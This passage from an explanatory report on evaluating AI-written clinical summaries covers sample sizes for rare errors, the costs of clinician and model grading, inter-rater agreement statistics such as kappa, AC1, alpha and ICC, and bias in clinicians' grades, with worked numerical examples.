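Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

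If graders find no serious errors in 130 texts, the number Tam and colleagues recommend for clinical uses, the true rate of serious errors could therefore still be as high as 2.3%. The table shows what it would take to lower that limit if each text takes ten minutes to grade and graders cost $100 an hour.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Clean texts needed | Hours, one rater | Hours, three raters | Pay, three raters |
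|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 17 | 50 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 50 | 150 | $15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | $150,000 |

Even the 0.1% rate in the last row is not especially strict, because a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a week would still have about one serious error a week.

These numbers are also minimums, because they apply only if the raters find no serious errors. If they find one, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 475 texts to show a rate below 1%. Even a good system will often produce at least one serious error in the sample. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the target, the chance of at least one in 300 texts is 78%.

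The rule also assumes that raters notice every serious error. If they notice 70%, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%. Three raters grading the same 300 texts would together catch 97%, provided they miss errors independently, but the limit would still be about 1%. In the same 150 hours, they could grade 900 texts with one rater per text. Even if each rater catches only 70% of serious errors, a clean result would then give a limit of about 0.5%. Using one rater per text is therefore better for this purpose, but the team still has to give some texts to several raters to estimate how many errors a single rater misses.

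### What automatic grading still costs

A model can grade answers for very little money. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of medical-answer rubrics for Japanese healthcare and used a model to apply them. On one graphics processor, the model made about 7,300 single-criterion judgments an hour, enough to grade about 560 answers at roughly 13 criteria each. The commercial models tested as graders cost between $0.0008 and $0.006 per judgment, and the project's commercial fees totaled $60. In the Rwandan comparison of graders, the most expensive model cost about $0.12 per answer.

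These fees depend on the grader's design. Each model added to a panel raises them, and *MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark of medical tasks, includes the use of its panel in its cost estimates. According to the trade article *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, graders that discuss a text over several rounds need more computing, and so does training one's own grader.

Clinicians' time costs much more than computing. Hisada and colleagues paid physicians about 860,000 yen to adapt and review the rubrics for 80 cases. They planned an hour for each case, not including the final review, in which the team settled disagreements. A language model had drafted the criteria, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of them from scratch, but they still had to read them all. While reviewing each rubric, two physicians also graded one answer to that case, which produced the expert labels for choosing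 the grader.

Canvas Medical's figures are larger. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on rubrics for 823 visits. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), values this time at $100 an hour, or about $92,000. Computing for all seven versions cost $25,334. The paper reports an average of 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, but the study used only 1,646 of those rubrics, and the 919 hours come to more than half an hour for each one used. A language model wrote rubrics for about two cents each, but the saving is useful only if those rubrics are good enough.

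Whether writing rubrics saves clinician time depends on how often a team reuses them. If two clinicians had instead graded one note per visit for each of the seven versions, at five minutes a note, the grading would have taken 960 hours, about as long as writing the rubrics. The rubrics would therefore start to save time after about seven versions. Grading each further version costs about $3,600 in computing, which covers ten notes per visit.

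Teams also have to check the grader against people. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested a model panel against the majority vote of seven physicians, so every text in the test needed seven expert readings. Checking takes even more reading when errors are rare. By the rule of three, a team that wants to show its grader misses fewer than 10% of serious errors needs about 30 such errors, and the grader has to catch them all. If one summary in a hundred contains a serious error, clinicians have to read about 3,000 summaries to find 30. The team can plant errors instead, but a grader that finds planted errors may still miss the ones that models make on their own.

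Finally, somebody has to review the texts the grader flags. If a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a week and the grader flags 5% of them, the review takes one clinician about eight hours a week, or more than 400 hours a year.

| Cost | Human grading | Automatic grading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and grading | About ten minutes per summary | Usually cents per text |
| Several graders | Multiplies clinicians' time | Multiplies computing |
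| Preparation | Training and practice cases | Rubrics and expert labels |
| Doubtful cases | Discussion or a further reviewer | Clinicians review flagged texts |
| New model version | Grade a new sample | Computing, plus new expert labels to recheck the grader |

### Making human grading cheaper

Grading only part of each text can save time. Bologna and colleagues compared ratings based on three sentences per answer with ratings based on six. The two correlated strongly (above 0.8), and grading three sentences took about half the time. Three sentences are enough to compare the average correctness of two models, but they can easily miss a single dangerous sentence. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random choice of three will miss it five times out of eight. Partial grading is also unsuited to finding omissions. The physicians often disagreed on whether answers mentioned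 the relevant risks, and Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because raters had to think about what an answer should have contained.

A hospital could also grade more of the texts, or parts of texts, in which serious errors are likely. Williams and colleagues found in their emergency department study that where errors occur may depend on their type, and Asgari and colleagues found most major hallucinations in the plan. The hospital could therefore concentrate on plans, or on patients whose medication has changed.

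When texts are sampled by risk, raters check few of the lower-risk ones. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's summaries are high-risk, and raters find six serious errors in 200 of these and none in 100 of the others. The simple average of 2% is misleading because the sample overrepresents high-risk summaries. Weighting the two groups by their real share gives 0.3%. But finding no errors in 100 lower-risk summaries only shows that their error rate is below 3%, and they make up nine tenths of the total, so the overall rate could still be close to 3%. Sampling by risk is a good way to find errors to fix, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is safe.

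Hospitals can also ask the treating physicians to grade the text, since they already know the patient and don't need to read the record again. Stanford University (2026) reports on a trial in which such physicians gave feedback on 100 AI discharge summaries. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The trial covered 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), so about three quarters had no detailed safety feedback. If busy physicians skipped the difficult cases, these figures understate the errors. The trial also still needed other raters. One physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it omitted that the patient had already completed a course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk.

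The cheapest source of human feedback is the edits clinicians make before they sign a draft. These cost nothing extra to collect, although the editing takes time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomized trial in Kyoto, physicians who edited a model's discharge summaries finished about a minute sooner than those who wrote their own, but the difference could be due to chance.

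Edits are hard to interpret because a clinician may change a sentence for its style or leave a wrong one alone for lack of time. Some edits make a note worse. In a study described in the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. Their edited notes scored slightly lower than the model's unedited drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45). With the model's help, the physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each note. That is too short to check a draft thoroughly against the patient's record, so the lack of an edit is only weak evidence that a sentence was correct.

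## How far clinicians agree, and how agreement is measured

A second rater doubles the cost of a review, but without one, researchers can't tell how much the grades depend on who gave them. They measure agreement between raters with several statistics, which can give very different values for the same grades. Two teams with identical grades could correctly report agreement of 0.29 and 0.91 if they used different statistics.

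### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of texts, or parts of texts, to which two raters give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that occur by chance. Two raters who each passed a random 90% of sentences would agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, a widely used correction, compares the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *C* that chance alone would produce:

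kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance would have it, and negative if they agree less often than that. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the chance term as

*C* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of texts in which each rater finds an error. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

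Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works for any number of raters, even if some skipped some texts. On an ordered scale, it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5.

Suppose two raters check the same 100 sections of AI text for errors:

| | Rater B finds an error | Rater B finds none |
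|---|---|---|
| Rater A finds an error | 2 | 4 |
| Rater A finds none | 4 | 90 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 sections, or 92%. Each rater flags 6 sections, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, and alpha is almost the same. The raters agree mainly about clean sections. Between them they flag ten sections, but both flag only two of those.

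The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term:

*C* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the average share of sections that the two raters flag. In the example *q* is 0.06, so *C* is about 0.113 and AC1 is about 0.91. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can come close to 1, while chance agreement on a yes-or-no question should never exceed 0.5.

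### Why rare errors lower kappa

The gap between the two statistics widens as errors become rarer. The table shows how two hypothetical raters of constant skill would do on two sets of text. Each independently notices 70% of the true errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct sections.

| Sections with a true error | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.95 |

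The raters have not changed, yet they agree more often in the second set and kappa falls by almost half. When only 2% of sections contain an error, each rater raises more false alarms (about 2 per 100 sections) than correct flags (1.4 per 100). One rater's flag is then a poor guide to what the other will flag, and the low kappa correctly reflects this.

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa tends to be lower once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the same pattern for larger groups of raters, with kappa highest when they use all the categories about equally often. Clinical text is usually far past the 60% mark. In the Tortus scribe study, for example, fewer than 2% of note sentences contained a hallucination. Kappas from studies with different error rates are therefore hard to compare,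 even if the raters were equally good.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 for such data, but AC1 has a serious weakness for error-finding because it can rise when a rater stops looking for errors. Suppose rater B in the first example stops reading and flags nothing, while rater A still flags six sections. Agreement rises to 94% and AC1 rises to 0.94, but kappa falls to 0, as it should, because B no longer helps to find errors.

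Agreement on errors alone is a more direct measure. It is twice the number of sections that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both raters, which gives 4 / 12, or 33%, in the example. Computer scientists call this the F1 score. *CARE* (2026), a study of safety checks for medical summaries, reports it for pairs of clinicians who labelled individual sentences. For omissions, the pairs scored 0.85 on summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 on notes on visits. For hallucinations, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, but some clinicians found only two in a whole dataset, so one changed verdict could have altered the score substantially.

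The same gap between statistics appears in a much larger set of grades. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided them into short sections. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. Pairs of them agreed on 85% of their verdicts, but alpha was only about 0.15. The published counts imply an AC1 of about 0.81 and agreement on errors alone of about 23%.

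Many papers translate such numbers into words, usually with Landis and Koch's scale, which labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the scale would label their agreement "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1.

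### How averaging raises reliability

For scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the texts. If *T* is the variance between texts and *N* is the variance that the raters add, the ICC for a single rater is

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *N*)

Averaging the scores of *k* raters cancels out part of their individual noise, so *N* shrinks to *N*/*k*. The ICC of the average, *R*, is therefore higher. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the relation in both directions:

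*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored models' diagnoses. The ICC was 0.972 for a single physician's scores and 0.986 for the mean of the two physicians' scores, as the formula predicts.

The difference is small with such reliable raters but large with less reliable ones. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports an ICC of 0.867 for the PDSQI-9 rubric and describes the reliability as high. That figure is for the mean of several physicians' grades. With five physicians, the formula gives 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57, for one physician's grades. Alpha, which describes individual grades, was 0.575 in the same study.

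The same calculation works for the separate items. The single-rater column below comes from the published ICCs.

| PDSQI-9 item | ICC, mean of five raters | ICC, one rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
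| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

In most rows, alpha is slightly below the single-rater ICC. One reason is that a physician who is consistently a point stricter than the others lowers alpha but not this form of the ICC.

The physicians agreed most on whether a summary had citations and whether it was brief. On accuracy, which should reveal hallucinations, differences between the summaries accounted for less than half of the variation in a single physician's scores. The averaged figure is the right one for a hospital that has five physicians grade every summary and uses their mean. Few hospitals do this, as the small panels in Yang and colleagues' review show.

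The published confidence intervals for these ICCs are also implausibly narrow. For accuracy, the ICC is 0.791, with an interval from 0.790 to 0.793. The same table reports Cronbach's alpha, which is mathematically identical to this form of the ICC, as 0.791 with an interval from 0.724 to 0.845.

An ICC also depends on the choice of texts. The Wisconsin team deliberately had models write some bad summaries, which made *T* large. If the differences in quality had been half as big and the physicians had disagreed just as much, *T* would have been a quarter of its size, and the ICC for one rater would have dropped from 0.57 to about 0.25. A hospital that compares two good systems is closer to this hypothetical case than to the Wisconsin study.

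Averaging probably also explains why a Belgian study found a high ICC even though pairs of clinicians agreed much less. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) describes the FRAIT project, in which 31 clinicians around Ghent graded summaries of 30 discharge letters, altered from real ones. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, and gave an overall rating from 1 to 4. The median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, with pairs ranging from 0.07 to 0.56, while the ICC was 0.945.

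Deschepper attributes the gap between the ICC of 0.945 and the median kappa of 0.36 partly to the layout questions, which clinicians nearly always answered with yes. Such lopsided answers do lower kappa, but averaging could also explain the gap. If 0.945 is the reliability of the average of all 31 clinicians, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.36 for one clinician, the same as the median kappa. For the content questions, the same formula converts the ICC of 0.908 to 0.24 for one clinician, and Fleiss' kappa for whether the content was right was also 0.240.

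The ICC of 0.776 for the overall rating applies to the average of all 31 clinicians. For a single clinician it is about 0.10, lower than the figure for the content questions. This seems at odds with Deschepper's conclusion that the clinicians shared similar global impressions and differed over details. The clinicians' combined ratings could distinguish the better summaries from the worse ones, but one clinician's rating of "good" or "very good" was weak evidence of a summary's quality.

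### Where agreement is high and where it is low

Clinicians agree most when the rubric already contains the answers. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues had six models diagnose 30 patients from written case descriptions, in English and in Polish. Physicians scored each answer out of 24, using a list of acceptable diagnoses, the findings for and against each one and the tests needed to confirm it. This task was closer to marking an exam than to searching a chart for missing facts. The physicians also had large differences to detect, since GPT-5 averaged about 19 points and the Polish model Bielik about 11. Even so, their totals differed on 125 of the 360 answers, mostly by one or two points.

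The opposite extreme comes from a radiology study. *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report, for 200 CT scans from a cancer center. A radiologist wrote one version, a specialized model from Rad AI wrote another, and GPT-4.1 wrote the third. Three oncologists and three radiologists who had not written the reports graded the impressions. In each group, 40 cases had two graders.

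The radiologists' alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, 0.30 for completeness and only 0.03 for correctness. The oncologists' alpha for clinical usefulness was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Neither group's alpha for harm exceeded 0.12. These estimates are rough, with only 40 shared cases per group, but they weaken one of the study's main results. Phadke and colleagues found no meaningful difference in correctness between the specialized model's impressions and the radiologists'. If correctness grades depend so little on the text, a real difference would be hard to detect. Rad AI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

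Most other results lie between these extremes. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (October 2026), Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues tested a ten-item rubric for AI output in healthcare. Fifteen clinicians graded 250 texts, images and videos in four settings, from replies to patients on Reddit to letters between physicians. They rated each rubric item on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or marked it as not applicable. Pairs of raters gave identical answers 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the setting.

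When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four grades into two, agree and disagree, the share of matching grades rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They interpret this as a sign that raters differed more in the strength of their opinion than in its direction. This is partly true, but merging grades would raise agreement anyway, because raters match more often by chance when they have fewer options. Two raters who each gave a positive grade at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of items.

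The team also reports Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, at 0.49 to 0.80. The team's weights give two raters 89% credit for agreement when they choose neighbouring grades on a four-point scale. "Disagree" and "agree" are neighbouring grades, so raters with opposite verdicts on whether an answer is safe would still get 89% credit.

The largest set of grades comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of answers to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. In 22.5% of cases, at least one physician disagreed with the others. Because the physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, close to the Ghent figure.

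| Study | What the raters did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | Scored diagnoses against a detailed key | ICC 0.972 for one rater |
| *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* | Scored summaries from 1 to 5 after training | Alpha 0.575; ICC 0.867 for the mean |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Judged criteria as met or not met | Kappa a little under 0.4 (calculated) |
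| Deschepper | Answered 94 yes-or-no questions per summary | Median kappa 0.36; ICC 0.945 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Graded ten items on a four-point scale | Identical answers 31–53%; AC2 0.49–0.80 |
| Cecil and Freedman | Looked for factual errors in short sections | 85%; alpha 0.15 |
| Phadke and colleagues | Graded impressions without training | Alpha −0.09 to 0.67 |

### Why clinicians disagree

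Some disagreement comes from the rubric. In Ghent, the clinicians agreed least about medication. The instructions called for "temporary medication" without defining it, so the clinicians disagreed about what belonged in the summary. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination and others did not.

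Raters can even disagree about whether a question applies. Before scoring synthesis on the PDSQI-9, each physician decided whether the notes contained anything to synthesize, and the physicians were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. The OMNI rubric requires raters to compare the AI text with the answer they imagine an expert would give, so two clinicians who imagine different answers will give different grades. Eight of the fifteen clinicians were only "somewhat confident" that they could make this comparison.

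Alpha can also be low when raters disagree little, if nearly all the scores are at the top of the scale. The radiologists in the Rad AI study gave all three versions average correctness scores between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3. With so little variation, a single 2 can lower alpha considerably. They agreed much better on conciseness, where GPT-4.1 averaged 1.36 and the other two versions averaged 2.72 and 2.80. The PDSQI-9 item on comprehensibility has the same problem. Its median score was 5, and no summary got a 1, because even weak models write clear sentences.

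Long source records further reduce agreement. In the PDSQI-9 study, physicians' scores for thoroughness spread further apart as the notes got longer (a correlation of 0.26). The effect was modest, but the notes were fairly short. When a chart is very long, a rater is more likely to miss a fact that a colleague notices.

Missing something in this way is a slip, and slips probably account for much of the disagreement over errors in long texts. Cecil and Freedman had adjudicators review 834 sections in which a first annotator or a language model had seen a possible error, or in which an error planted by the researchers had gone unnoticed. In 70% of the comparisons between a first annotator and a medical expert, the annotator had passed a section that the expert then marked as wrong. The reverse happened in less than 3%. Differences of opinion would probably be less one-sided. But after their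 own first reading, the experts saw comments describing the suspected errors and could revise their verdicts, so some may have accepted a suggestion they would not have thought of themselves.

Differences in medical opinion are common, and they remain even when everyone has read the text carefully and understood the rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement on breast biopsies overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia, or abnormal cells.

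In HealthBench, though, physicians were no more likely to disagree when a question concerned a point on which medicine has no clear answer. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked important context or was ambiguously worded. The physicians who built the benchmark had labelled both kinds of question. Medical uncertainty perhaps made no difference because a criterion for an unsettled question often only requires the answer to admit the uncertainty, and two physicians with opposite views can both see whether it does.

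Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to separate the influence of the physician from that of the criterion. Physicians' individual strictness or leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the grades, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That share includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement, because their model has no separate term for the answer under review. Judging from the rate at which pairs disagreed, about 60% of the variation arose between physicians who graded the same answer. A few bad raters were not the problem, since removing the grades of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

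These causes can overlap, as they did in a study of cases from molecular tumour boards, which are meetings where specialists choose cancer treatments based on a tumour's genetics. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases by how safely an AI could respond to them. They agreed on 34, for a kappa of 0.553. Missing clinical information played a part in seven of the 16 disagreements. In those seven, one oncologist applied the written definitions strictly, and the paper suggests that the other may have followed preferred clinical practice. Clearer instructions could have settled this difference of medical opinion in advance.

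Teams can separate the causes of disagreement if they record them. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements between two annotators and sorted them into five categories, including errors or omissions that would not change a clinical decision and conclusions that would lead to different treatment. Few teams do this. A better test would be to return disputed texts to the original raters after a few weeks. Raters would probably change grades they had given by mistake and repeat those that reflected a firm opinion. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians grade six answers per format twice, which was too few to show anything.

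### What reduces disagreement

Training raters is the most common remedy for low agreement, but there is little evidence that it works. The PDSQI-9 raters had trained together, yet their alpha for accuracy was only 0.394. Phadke and colleagues did not train their raters, because they wanted ordinary clinical opinions, and got 0.03 for correctness. Training may explain the higher figure, but the two studies also used different scales and very different texts. To measure the effect of training, a team would have to assign raters to it at random and have all of them grade the same texts.

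Thirteen of the fifteen OMNI raters found an introductory meeting with worked examples helpful. Medical seniority does not obviously substitute for such training, since junior and senior physicians gave similar PDSQI-9 scores, although the comparison covered only 48 summaries. If a team retrains its raters until they agree, as the QUEST framework recommends, the final agreement figure partly measures how well they have learned the trainers' view, which limits its value as evidence of quality.

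In HealthBench, criteria that called for a value judgment produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length of the criteria together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Rewording the criteria might therefore do little to improve agreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas did not test this. The diagnosis study suggests that a much bigger change, listing the acceptable answers for each case, can work very well. This takes a physician's time for each case, and it suits diagnoses better than summaries, which can be correct in many ways.

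Grading smaller units improves agreement on some criteria and reduces it on others. Bologna and colleagues had physicians grade answers to patients' questions both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The researchers also combined the sentence grades into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
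|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A physician can usually tell from one sentence whether a stated dose is right. Relevance is harder to judge from a single sentence because it depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Raters also need the whole answer to see whether it leaves out risks. In a survey, the physicians said they felt more accurate when grading sentence by sentence, but found it harder when context mattered.

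Agreement on correctness may have improved less than it appears. The figures are Randolph's kappa, in which chance agreement depends only on the number of options (one third for three options). Like AC1, it stays high when nearly all the grades are the same, so it rises as grades cluster near the top of the scale, even if the raters are no better at picking out the same wrong sentence. The answers written by doctors averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when the raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence.

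Larger units have an advantage when errors are rare. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts on AI summaries of mental health records with a human annotator's. When the unit was the whole summary, 35% of verdicts were positive, and kappa and AC1 no longer diverged. But this approach counts a summary with one error the same as a summary with twenty.

Averaging scores from more raters reliably reduces the effect of random differences between them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability of the PDSQI-9's accuracy item from 0.43 to 0.80 would take six physicians per summary, or about an hour of physician time. Reaching 0.80 for the overall rating in Ghent would take 36 clinicians. Adding raters does not correct an error that most of them miss or a preference that they share, because averaging does not remove a consistent bias.

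Discussion works best for correcting oversights. A rater who missed a wrong dose will usually accept the correction once a colleague points it out. Discussion is less effective at resolving differences of opinion. Rutunda and colleagues' evaluators still disagreed on some items after discussing them. Cecil and Freedman gave some disputed sections to two medical experts each, and the two disagreed in 22 of 114 cases, even though both had read the earlier annotators' comments.

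Agreement is high almost by definition after raters have discussed their grades, so a team should calculate it from the grades they gave beforehand, as Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues did.

### What forced consensus hides

Many studies need one final grade per text, and the rule for reaching it can change the result more than the grading does. Cecil and Freedman's data include 1,741 sections that several first annotators had checked. All of a section's annotators agreed that it contained an error in only six cases. Counting only unanimous verdicts would therefore suggest that the chatbots almost never made mistakes, but the medical experts found errors in about 700 of the 834 sections they reviewed. Those 834 also included some sections with only one first annotator.

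Agreement between two clinicians does not guarantee that a label is correct. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, two internists labelled 300 sentences from 15 hospital admissions according to how well one document supported the other. They agreed on 81%, with a weighted kappa of 0.647. In 58 cases, the internists gave the same label but a language model gave a different one. A third reviewer, who did not know the earlier labels, agreed with the model's label in 26 of them. These sentences were unusually hard, since they were reviewed because the model's label differed. Still, the internists' matching labels would normally have become the reference answer without further review.

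Some rules remove the hardest cases. The myeloma team excluded questions that both annotators had declined to answer and those that the senior haematologist could not decide. Rutunda and colleagues dropped the items on which their evaluators remained divided. To build the answer sets for testing error detectors, Cecil and Freedman left out sections on which their adjudicators disagreed. These choices are understandable because a test needs an answer, but they mean that the results only show how well a system does on cases that clinicians could settle. The excluded cases are likely to include many in which a mistake is easy to make.

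Phadke and colleagues go further and argue that low agreement on radiology impressions reflects legitimate differences in clinical judgment and style, which a consensus would conceal. This is convincing for preferences, since an oncologist and a radiologist may want different things from the same report. It is much less convincing for correctness, because whether an impression names the correct side of the body is a question of fact. An alpha of 0.03 could just as well come from careless reading or from a scale on which almost everything gets the top score.

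Averages and majority votes also hide the difference between a clear case and a disputed one. If one physician gives a summary 1 for accuracy and another gives it 5, the recorded average is 3, a grade neither chose. If five physicians vote on whether a discharge letter is safe to send, a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. A letter that split the vote needs another review before it goes to the patient's doctor, but a hospital that keeps only the final label cannot identify it.

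## Bias in clinicians' grades

Rater bias occurs when raters consistently err in the same direction, so averaging their grades cannot remove it. If all of them make the same mistake, their grades match and the agreement statistics look excellent.

Suppose a team plants errors in five summaries, so it knows the correct accuracy score for each. Raters A and B always score one point too high. Raters C and D sometimes score one point too high and sometimes one point too low.

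| Summary | Correct score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

A and B agree perfectly, so their kappa is 1. But if the hospital releases summaries that score 4 or more, they pass three summaries when only one deserves it. C and D never agree, yet the average of their two scores is right every time. Real errors seldom cancel this neatly, but they do shrink with more raters. If every rater has the same bias *b* and adds random errors with standard deviation *s*, the expected squared error of the average of *k* raters is

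*b*² + *s*²/*k*

With *b* and *s* both equal to one point, this is 2 for one rater, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. Only the second term depends on the number of raters. To measure the first term, a team needs evidence other than more grades, such as errors it planted or labels it assigned.

### Strict and lenient raters

Leniency distorts results most when a text has to reach a fixed score. When two systems are compared, a rater who scores both a point too high does not change the difference between them, except near the top of the scale, where a 5 cannot become a 6. The leniency cancels out only if each rater grades both systems equally often. In the radiology study by Phadke and colleagues, every rater graded all three versions of each assigned case, so one person's strictness could not favour any version.

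Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly individual physicians grade explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades. But their analysis compares physicians with one another, so it cannot detect leniency that all of them share.

Discussion can also hide which rater was stricter. In the Rwandan study, two raters had to bring their scores within one point of each other. Williams and colleagues, who later used these scores to test model graders, acknowledge that nobody recorded how the discussions changed them. If a strict rater gave an answer 2, a lenient one gave it 5, and the strict rater then moved to 4, the final scores would show neither the original gap nor who had moved. Keeping the first scores would preserve this information with almost no extra work.

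### Belief about the author

Some biases affect only certain texts. A rater who distrusts AI may read a passage more sceptically if they know a model wrote it, and may accept a doubtful sentence if they know it came from a specialist.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians graded psychological advice without knowing whether an AI or an expert had written it. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance, yet they gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This could reflect a prejudice against AI, but clinicians may also have guessed "expert" because they liked the advice.

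To find out which it is, researchers have to change the label but keep the text the same. Several recent experiments did this with readers who were not clinicians. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants slightly preferred AI-written messages, but were more satisfied when told that their clinician was the author. This effect was small and did not depend on whether the label was true. More than 75% were satisfied whatever the author or label.

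Studies in other fields have found larger effects. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people evaluating literary passages chose the AI text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were reversed. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the same AI advice scored almost half a standard deviation higher for overall quality with an "Expert" label than with none. But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of labels on how 254 people rated very short stories for creativity or enjoyment. The labels did change how long readers thought the stories had taken to write.

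These results make a label effect among clinicians plausible, but they don't show how large it would be. It would probably be smaller for error counts than for impressions of quality, because checking a dose against the chart leaves less room for prejudice.

### The Rwandan odds ratio

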